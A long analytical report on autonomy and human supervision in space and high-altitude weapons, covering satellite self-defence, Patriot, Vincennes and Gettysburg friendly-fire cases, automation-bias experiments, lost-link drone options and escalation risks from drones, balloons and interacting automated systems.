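Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* argues that the American weapons in orbit are probably jammers or spoofers, which transmit false signals. American policy is to avoid creating debris, which would endanger the country's own satellites. The foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from weapons tests by four countries, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. The inference that the current weapons are jammers or spoofers is reasonable, but General Stephen Whiting, the head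 of Space Command, has asked for weapons that destroy their targets as well as ones that do not, according to TWZ's *New Anti-Satellite Weapons Now Officially A Top U.S. Priority* (2026).

"Defending" may also mean more than protecting satellites. *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit* (Dinner, 2026) reported that the Space Force described the weapons' purpose as protecting American forces from "space-enabled attacks". An attack on an aircraft carrier is space-enabled if a satellite guides the missile, so the weapons might jam a Chinese satellite that had not threatened any other satellite.

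The only public information on who controls the weapons is a spokesperson's statement to ABC News, reported in *Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026), that they can serve offensive and defensive purposes "at the direction of combatant commands". That places the authority with a commander such as Whiting, under the president and the defense secretary. The statement leaves open whether a person must approve each use, whether the commander can delegate the decision, and whether a weapon that has lost its link may act on earlier permission. Meink also promised "large numbers of highly autonomous systems", but he runs both the Air Force and the Space Force and may have meant aircraft.

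General Douglas Schiess, the new head of the Space Force, said "it was time" to acknowledge US weapons in orbit. Chinese and Russian advances prompted the decision, according to *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit* (Novelly, 2026). Experts warned that China and Russia might respond with more open action of their own, according to Novelly's earlier report, *US military has ‘on-orbit’ space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals* (2026).

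Within weeks, China reportedly fired a weapon from a satellite. *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) relays Reuters' account that Shiyan-33 tried to shoot down a missile launched from Earth in October. It is unclear whether the shot succeeded, and the Pentagon said it was aware of a test but confirmed no details. American officials also see the weapon as a threat to satellites, because if it can hit a missile in space, it might hit a satellite too. The test was probably not a reply to Meink, since Shiyan-33 had been in orbit since March. Nothing public indicates whether a Chinese officer approved the shot itself or only the test plan.

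### The case for automatic self-defence

A satellite that can protect itself does not depend on a link that an enemy may have jammed. Software can also watch thousands of satellites at once, which human controllers cannot. How much autonomy helps depends on what is approaching the satellite. The table assumes a 100 kg satellite with a one-newton thruster and ignores the curvature of the orbits.

| Approaching object | Closing speed | Time to cover the last kilometre | How far the target can move in that time |
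|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite on a slow approach | 1 m/s | 17 minutes | 5 km |
| Satellite on a fast approach | 10 m/s | 100 seconds | 50 m |
| Projectile released nearby | 150 m/s | 7 seconds | About 20 cm |

Seventeen minutes is enough for a controller with a working link, but not for one whose satellite will be out of contact for the next hour. Automatic evasion would help most in that second case. Even instant automatic evasion achieves almost nothing against a projectile. The third row is realistic, because in 2020 a Russian satellite released an object at an estimated speed of more than 100 m/s, in what the United States called a weapons test.

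To escape such a projectile, a satellite has to move before the other satellite releases it, when there is no proof of an attack. An approach to inspect a satellite can look the same as an approach to destroy it. *How the U.S., Russia and China Aim to Fight*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, explains that a satellite may come close to launch a weapon, ram the target, push it out of its orbit, block its view or gather intelligence. In 2022 China's Shijian-21 towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of geostationary orbit. The same technique would work on another country's active satellite.

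Better sensors solve only part of this problem. Suppose ICEYE-X36 had carried a jammer programmed to switch on if anything came within 100 m. By one estimate Cosmos 2612 came that close, and by another it stayed well outside that range. An onboard radar could have measured the distance, but not shown whether the Russians wanted photographs, had lost control of their satellite or were about to attack.

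Mistakenly moving away does much less harm than mistakenly striking back. If software mistakes an inspection for an attack and moves the satellite, the owner loses some fuel and perhaps a day's images. The owner can limit the loss by capping the number of automatic escapes. The software also needs recent data on other satellites to avoid hitting one, and those data go out of date while the link is down. With a cap and recent data, automatic evasion is a modest extension of what Starlink satellites already do.

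Automatic jamming is harder to judge. Jamming that only confuses an incoming weapon's sensor resembles the decoys a warship releases, and its effect ends when the transmitter switches off. But if jamming cuts a foreign satellite's link to its controllers, they could lose the ability to order the satellite to back off.

The case for automatically destroying or permanently disabling a pursuer is weak. Once the pursuer has released a projectile, destroying the pursuer does not save the target. Shooting earlier might save it, but that decision would depend on guessing the pursuer's purpose, and a slow approach usually leaves time for people to make that judgment. Cosmos 2612 took 17 days to reach ICEYE-X36, long enough for the American government to ask Moscow what the satellite was doing.

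## What a human supervisor can and cannot stop

A slow approach like that of Cosmos 2612 gives a supervisor time to think, but stopping a mistaken attack also requires accurate information, an understanding of how the system behaves, the authority to refuse and a working means to stop the weapon.

Supervision can fail in five ways when an officer oversees a drone gliding from a balloon towards a missile launcher. The picture of the launcher may be an hour old. The software may present another target before the officer has finished examining the first. The officer may believe that the drone will wait for a final order when its settings let it attack without one. A junior officer may have permission to confirm targets but not to reject them. An enemy may jam the link that would carry the order to break off.

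*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two more general tests of human control. The system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and investigators must be able to trace that behaviour to someone who understood the system and could influence it. A commander who sets careful limits the night before an attack might pass both tests without watching it. An officer who approves every target without knowing how the software picked it fails the second test.

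### Operator workload

An operator who needs 10 seconds per decision can review 18 proposed engagements in three minutes, about the length of a boost phase. If the software proposes 40, the operator has no time to review the other 22. The system will not carry out those 22 if it needs the operator's approval to fire (a human in the loop), but it will carry them out if it fires unless the operator vetoes (a human on the loop).

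Queues form well before the operator reaches that limit. If engagements arrive at random, one every 20 seconds on average, they wait an average of about 5 seconds for the operator's attention. At one every 12 seconds, the operator can still keep up, but the average wait rises to 25 seconds.

Some plans for Golden Dome would leave fewer people to review engagements. Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the companies developing interceptors, described software that recommends intercepts while people move from in the loop to on the loop. The team could then shrink from a dozen people to "two men in a can", according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). If each review took 10 seconds, a dozen people could review 216 engagements in three minutes, and two could review 36.

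More time does not help if the rules tell the operator to accept bad targets. Operators of Israel's Lavender system reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target, which is often cited as an example of rushed approval. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. An operator who spent ten minutes on each target under the same rules might have approved the same targets.

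Operators can also have too little to do. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the US Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that Vane was trying to understand why American crews had shot down two friendly aircraft the year before.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

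The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that can destroy aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft a request for an identification code and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

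The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many causes that British investigators found. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without any warning to the crew. The Patriot software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending aircraft met them. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider airspace picture. The battery also lacked one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used.

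The crew had the authority to hold fire, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so they could check each target again before firing. This precaution contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in April. Radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor detected the F/A-18 and destroyed it.

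According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

How large the problem looks depends on what the two losses are compared with. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so Patriots shot down about one in 20,000. Both rates are correct, and they differ because friendly flights outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Even very rare errors therefore accounted for a large share of the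 shots, as with the false alerts in a search for missile launchers.

The Patriots also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. It concluded that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but had been poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator control.

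Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had warned about these problems in 1992, so he had an interest in showing he had been right. But the British investigators and the Defense Science Board also criticised how crews were trained to trust the system. Hawley wrote that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even if someone is sitting at the controls.

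### Vincennes and Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that distrusting a machine can be as harmful as trusting it too much. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner, and the crew rejected the result under extreme stress.

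The US Navy's own inquiry supports the narrower claim that accurate information was available on the ship, but the captain acted on what his crew told him. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but Aegis did not identify it as an airliner. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

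A crew with newer equipment made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One jet was lost after its two crew members ejected, and the missile fired at the other passed just behind it. No one died. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew thought that all friendly aircraft had landed and that one of the jets was an anti-ship missile. The Link 16 data network had been down for about three hours that evening, and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been unreliable for weeks, but the crew believed both were working.

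Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch ordered a ceasefire almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. He had the authority and a working radio circuit, but did not understand the situation quickly enough. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they see a mistake.

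### Petrov and the 1983 false alarm

The usual example of a person who stopped a machine's error is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The satellite warning system indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

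Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but by Petrov's own account, he telephoned them and reported a malfunction. He doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been far from certain.

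Petrov had information that did not come from the satellites, and he had several minutes to think. An officer supervising interceptors in orbit would have seconds, and might see only tracks produced by the same satellites that raised the alarm. Petrov also did not control any weapons. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to respond, so nobody can know whether his judgment prevented a war.

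### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews trusted their system too much and the *Vincennes* crew may have trusted theirs too little, but a few accidents are not enough to tell how common either error is. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

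People who knew least about AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with some knowledge and experience, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and recognize its limits as they learn more.

The experiment is weaker evidence of harmful trust than those figures suggest, because changing an answer was sometimes the right thing to do. Participants also had good reason to listen to advice, since they could barely do the task on their own. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5.

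In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, cadets followed that advice and changed to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the comparison group. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

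The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the AI or analyst as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when testing was still under way. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases.

Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. They acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their own answers. The 45% probably overstates distrust, because the number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. This suggests that the count includes people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

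The comparison does not prove that military training made the difference. Before receiving any advice, the cadets already got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The public had also taken the test in 2022, before chatbots became widely used. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, so their results are weak evidence of how an officer would perform after eight quiet hours on watch. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a threat when the software gives no alert.

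Research outside the armed forces suggests that motivation affects automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. The evidence was weakest when experts did tasks from their real jobs. Many of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers, who judged unfamiliar matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Officers care far more about the result than these workers do, but they may be tired, frightened and short of time.

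More reliable software may not solve the problem either. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a thousand correct alerts may not check the next one carefully.

### When human approval adds errors or delays

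Some officers and engineers argue that requiring human approval can make a weapon less safe or less useful. People also misidentify aircraft even when little automation is involved. In March 2026, a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members survived, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The military was still investigating the cause at the time.

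Another objection to human control is that it causes delay. *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence* (Hetherington, 2021), by a US Air Force major who studied a possible war with China, recommended giving priority to fully autonomous munitions and to aircraft with a human on the loop. Even Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, because people who tried to control each shot could be overwhelmed.

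After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain approval, so the order in effect removed the Patriots from the war. The units did not fire again, and fortunately there were no more incoming missiles for them to stop.

The argument about delay is much weaker for attacks from the stratosphere. A drone released from a balloon may glide for more than an hour, so a 10-second decision adds less than 0.3% to that time, whereas the same pause would reduce a boost-phase interceptor's reach.

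Whether a supervisor's errors outweigh the machine's depends on how much harm each kind does. Suppose software proposes 100 attacks, ten of them mistaken, and a supervisor blocks six of the mistaken attacks but also nine of the 90 correct ones. For drones hunting truck-mounted launchers, sparing six wrongly targeted vehicles is easily worth missing nine launchers that the army may find again. For a system defending a city against nuclear missiles, nine missed intercepts could be far worse than six wasted interceptors.

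### Lost link

Most unmanned aircraft detect a lost link with an onboard timer that resets whenever it receives one of the controllers' regular signals. If the timer runs out, the software follows an instruction that someone chose before the mission. A short timer may trigger that instruction during a brief interruption, while a long one lets the drone fly on without control. At 150 km/h, a drone travels 1.25 km in 30 seconds and 12.5 km in five minutes.

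Suppose a balloon 300 km inside hostile territory releases a gliding drone from a height of 18 km. An officer has approved an attack on a radar 100 km away, and then the link fails. The mission planners had four basic options for what the drone would do in this situation.

| Instruction | What the drone does | Result deep in hostile territory |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies to a preset recovery point | It can glide only 180 km, so it comes down in enemy territory |
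| Wait | Circles and listens for a signal | It can circle for about 32 minutes and still reach the radar, but the approval gets older |
| Continue | Attacks the approved target | It may destroy the radar, but nobody can cancel the attack |
| Destroy itself | Explodes or dives into the ground | It keeps its technology from the enemy but may hurt people below |

Planners can combine these instructions. The drone might wait for 30 minutes and then attack if the target is a fixed radar. If the target is a truck that could have moved, the drone might wait and then crash in an empty area chosen beforehand. If it searched for the truck, it would be selecting a target by itself. The balloon needs its own instruction in case the link fails before it releases the drone. Keeping the drone attached prevents an unauthorised attack, but the balloon will carry a warhead wherever the wind takes it.

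If the drones destroy themselves when they lose contact, an enemy who learns this can defend against all of them with a cheap jammer.

Several weapons that fly well below the stratosphere can already keep operating without a data link. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing their connection. In the June 2025 drone attacks on Russian airfields, Ukrainian operators chose the target groups, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing contact with their pilots. In Libya, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones reportedly attacked retreating forces without a data link, although the manufacturer disputes that they were fully autonomous. None of these accounts fully describes what the drones were instructed to do if they lost their link, and armies have good reason to keep such instructions secret.

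### Limits, rehearsals and expiry

A supervisor may be overloaded, misinformed or out of contact, so commanders also need to limit what a weapon can do beforehand. Limits on area are the simplest. Cutting a drone's search radius from 10 km to 2 km reduces the area by a factor of 25, and reduces the number of vehicles it could attack by mistake by roughly the same factor. Limiting the number of shots caps the damage if the software repeats an error.

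Limits on target type work only if the weapon can distinguish between those types. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, he called for "much more restrictive rules of engagement". A ban on shooting at aircraft would not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the Patriot crews thought they were firing at missiles. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, based on the missiles Iraq had, might have saved the Tornado.

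Commanders can also set rules that make a weapon more cautious when its information gets worse. For example, a ship's software could require voice confirmation from the carrier before any shot if Link 16 or the identification equipment has failed. This might have helped the *Gettysburg*, whose crew did not realise that the equipment was unreliable, but only if the software had detected the failures. The rule would also slow the ship's response to a real missile, and an enemy could trigger it by jamming the network.

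Rehearsals can teach operators when to doubt a system. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot crews train on confusing situations with "unbriefed surprises". The Army later added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Instructors could also insert simulated false tracks into ordinary shifts, which would give bored operators practice and show commanders how many errors the operators catch.

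A second officer's approval helps most when that officer uses different information from the first. If each officer independently misses 20% of mistaken targets, both miss only 4%. The second approval also takes time. If the officers review each target one after the other and take 10 seconds each, they delay every attack by 20 seconds. A single pair that finishes each target before starting the next can review only nine in three minutes.

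Logs can help prevent a mistake from being repeated, though they cannot stop it the first time. The recordings from the *Vincennes* let investigators compare what the crew had reported with what the ship's sensors had measured. A drone that destroys itself also destroys its log, so it has to transmit the important entries beforehand or leave a copy on the balloon. The log also has to include the weapon's settings. If the F/A-18 investigators had known only that someone had ordered the launchers to ready status, they could have mistaken the order for a deliberate decision to fire.

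Automatic expiry deals most directly with lost links and outdated approvals. The drone carries a clock, and an approval lapses after a set time unless an officer renews it, so the attack can stop without a signal getting through. The right period depends on the target. Approval to attack a fixed radar in an empty area might last a day, but approval for a parked truck might need to lapse after ten minutes.

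If an approval expires after ten minutes, a drone flying at 150 km/h covers 25 km before it needs another. An officer who approved an attack on the truck when the drone was 100 km away would have to renew the approval when it was within 25 km of the target, where the enemy is most likely to be jamming. If the renewal did not arrive, the drone would have to break off, and the army would lose the drone and probably its chance to hit the truck. Commanders unwilling to accept such losses will be tempted to make the approval last longer.

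## How unmanned systems at high altitude raise or lower the risk of escalation

A conflict escalates when it becomes more intense or spreads over a larger area. A supervisor can remove one cause of escalation by stopping a mistaken attack, but even an unarmed balloon that works as intended can start a crisis. The risk depends largely on what a rival government thinks the machine is for, how quickly that government has to respond, and whether anyone dies.

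### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues in *Wargame of Drones* that states typically escalate less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Losing a drone usually does its owner less harm, so leaders see less need to weaken the rival's forces, and the loss also angers them less.

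To test this, he recruited 28 people with national security experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team played an American planning staff and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

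None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred protests, threats of sanctions or shows of force, and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew would have been only one in 35.

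The teams that lost an MC-12 lost both a crewed aircraft and four lives, so the games alone cannot show which loss mattered. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American officers. On average, they chose stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot survived.

All the participants were American, nobody played the opposing side, and presidents may weigh public opinion more than planners do. The drone was an old model that cost just over $4 million. Lin-Greenberg expects countries to show less restraint after repeated losses, especially if they have few drones. A country that loses one of its few radar satellites may also show less restraint.

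Deaths do not always lead to strikes. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. President Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but did not attack.

The drawback of this calmer response is that leaders who expect to lose only a machine may take more risks. Lin-Greenberg argued in *Game of Drones* that drones make confrontations more frequent but less intense, and Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that he calls the greater frequency a moral hazard. Another of his wargames suggested that leaders are more willing to shoot at a rival's aircraft if it has no crew.

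Unmanned aircraft could make each confrontation less likely to lead to war but also make confrontations more frequent. Whether the overall danger rises depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has reliable figures for either. Suppose two rivals have ten confrontations a year, each with a 2% chance of leading to war. The yearly risk of war is about 18%. If unmanned aircraft halve the chance to 1% but triple the number of confrontations to 30, the yearly risk rises to 26%.

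### The shootdowns of 2019 and 2023

Early on 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz. TWZ noted that this type of drone flies at up to about 65,000 feet (20 km), so hitting it took a sophisticated radar-guided missile.

U.S. Central Command (2019) said that the drone was in international airspace. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that Iran gave two warnings and ordered the shot only after the drone entered Iranian airspace, according to CGTN's *General* (2019). An American spokesman said that no aircraft had received a warning, according to Military.com's *CENTCOM* (2019). Hajizadeh also said that his forces had chosen not to fire at an American patrol plane with 35 people on board. If that is true, the Iranians made the same distinction between crewed and unmanned aircraft as Lin-Greenberg's teams.

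President Trump suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had fired the missile and said that a person on board the drone would have made "a big, big difference", according to the United States Institute of Peace. He still approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites that day, but cancelled them shortly before they were due. He later said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

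The case supports Lin-Greenberg's argument, but less strongly than the outcome suggests, because the president came within minutes of an attack that could have killed many people. It also supports the argument about probing. Task & Purpose reported that this was the third time in a month that Iran or its allies had fired at an American military drone. The United States had not responded to the earlier shots with force. That December, by contrast, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and two days later American aircraft bombed the Iranian-backed militia that Washington blamed.

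The Chinese balloon of 2023 moved much more slowly. American forces detected it near Alaska on 28 January, and it later drifted over several military installations. President Biden approved a shootdown on 1 February, but his commanders advised him to wait until the balloon was over water because falling wreckage could have killed people. A fighter destroyed it on 4 February.

China said the balloon was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. It called the shootdown an overreaction, and its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The American secretary of state had already postponed a visit to Beijing and did not go until June.

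| | Global Hawk, 2019 | Chinese balloon, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the shot | Iran's Revolutionary Guards; it is not clear at what level | President Biden |
| Time before the shot | Just under four hours after take-off, by Iran's account | Seven days after detection |
| Response of the owner | Strikes approved and cancelled; a cyberattack and new sanctions | Protests and a refused phone call |
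| Deaths | None | None |

The Chinese balloon drifted across North America for about a week in early 2023, which gave Biden time to consult his advisers and choose where the wreckage would fall. But Americans could see the balloon from the ground, so the public also had time to press him to shoot it down. Radar operators then adjusted their equipment to pick up more small, slow objects. Between 10 and 12 February, American fighters shot down three of them over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. Biden said a few days later that all three were probably private or scientific balloons.

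### Decoys, sensors and weapons that look alike

In February 2023, pilots and commanders could not tell what they were shooting at. The US Army plans a balloon swarm, SWARMS, that would mix decoys with sensors, jammers and mock weapons to create the same uncertainty.

Evans, the Army intelligence official behind the plan, told Breaking Defense that commanders might launch such a swarm at the start of hostilities or just after a worrying incident, when "you just need to get sensors in the air". Even if a commander launched the balloons only to find out what was happening, the other side would see 200 unidentified objects approaching when it already feared an attack.

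A few armed balloons are enough to make the whole swarm worth shooting at. Suppose an interceptor costs $1 million and an armed balloon would cause $50 million in damage. Shooting at every balloon is then worthwhile if more than one in 50 is armed, which means at least five in a swarm of 200.

A defender short of interceptors might instead attack the islands and ships that launch the balloons. Those attacks could kill sailors, which would end the calming effect of losing only machines.

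Russia's nuclear doctrine makes a mass launch riskier still. The November 2024 version lists a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or unmanned vehicles across the country's border among the conditions in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The text leaves unclear whether balloons count. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night without provoking a nuclear response, so the threshold appears to be much higher in practice than on paper.

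Two older cases also ended without fighting. In early 1956 the United States began a programme called Genetrix, releasing about 500 balloons with cameras to drift across the Soviet Union. The Soviet government protested and shot many down, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights within weeks. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile launched from a submarine. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before officers concluded that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

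Advance notice works only if the right people receive it and believe it. It also conflicts with the purpose of a decoy swarm. An army that wants its enemy to waste missiles has to make harmless balloons look dangerous, so the enemy has little reason to believe a promise that a particular swarm is unarmed.

### Automated responses that feed on each other

People usually have hours to identify a balloon. If both sides let software respond, their rules can interact to cause an escalation neither side wanted, even if each set of rules is sensible on its own.

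A harmless example of escalation between automated systems occurred on Amazon in 2011, when two sellers let software set the price of a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost more than $23 million. Neither program was faulty, but nobody had tested them together.

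Satellites could get into a similar cycle. Suppose an American satellite starts jamming when anything comes within 50 km, and a Chinese satellite's software treats jamming as an attack and calls in two more satellites. As those approach, more American satellites start jamming. If each response is 1.3 times as strong as the last, the tenth is almost 14 times as strong as the original action. At 0.8 times, the tenth response has only about 11% of the original strength, and the exchange dies out.

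Engineers can design software to calm a confrontation, for example by capping its response or requiring a person to approve a second response. Software also feels no anger or fear. But a cap on one side does not stop the other side's software from escalating, and neither government is likely to reveal the rules its software follows.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the best-known wargame on this subject. In its future conflict, China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and all four have autonomous weapons. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, but the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation.

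Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The game escalated until people died, and "it was a different game after that". This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that deaths change how people respond, and it also shows how fighting between machines can lead to deaths.

RAND called its study exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often machine speed causes escalation. The players used autonomy as a signal, but if a government announces that its satellites will fire automatically, the enemy cannot see whether that setting is on.

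Automating a threat may make it more effective if the enemy believes it is automated. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems appeared more credible because humans had less control over them. The same loss of control would make the threat harder to call off after a false alarm.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports more reassuring results. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played through a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Half the groups knew how much the rival relied on artificial intelligence, and the rest did not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how strongly the two sets of groups responded. More than 60% in each condition combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions,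 and nobody relied on military options alone in the first round.

With so few players, the CSIS games could have missed a moderate effect. Unlike in RAND's game, people made every decision at human speed, and only their knowledge of the rival's software varied. The result is evidence that officials do not panic when a rival adopts artificial intelligence, but it is little evidence of what happens when machines on both sides respond within seconds.

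The discussions in those games are more relevant to balloons. Many players wanted to send extra surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region but worried that the rival's warning software might mistake them for preparations to attack. CSIS thinks this mistake is unlikely because wars are rare, so software trained on past crises would usually predict no war. That reasoning assumes the new situation resembles the old ones. No army has ever launched 200 balloons, so the software could not have learned from past examples.

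### Satellites that serve nuclear and conventional war

The United States built infrared satellites to detect a Soviet nuclear attack, and used them in 1991 to warn of Iraqi Scud missiles. In January 2020, it used their successors to warn troops in Iraq of incoming Iranian missiles. Some American communications satellites carry both nuclear orders and ordinary battlefield messages.

An enemy in a conventional war therefore has good reason to blind or jam these satellites. But their owner also needs them to detect a nuclear attack, and may conclude from the interference that one is coming. The nuclear policy researcher James Acton called this danger "misinterpreted warning" in a 2018 article, *Escalation through Entanglement*. That year's US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning systems.

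When a satellite stops transmitting, its operators cannot tell from the silence alone whether it has a fault, is being jammed or has been destroyed by a weapon. The loss of signal can therefore cause alarm, and so could a satellite that automatically starts jamming because it misclassifies an approach as an attack.

CSIS warns that attacks on a rival's military networks could set off a "dead hand", a reference to a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons after an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, that system still left the final step to officers in a bunker, but they would have had to decide with very little information.

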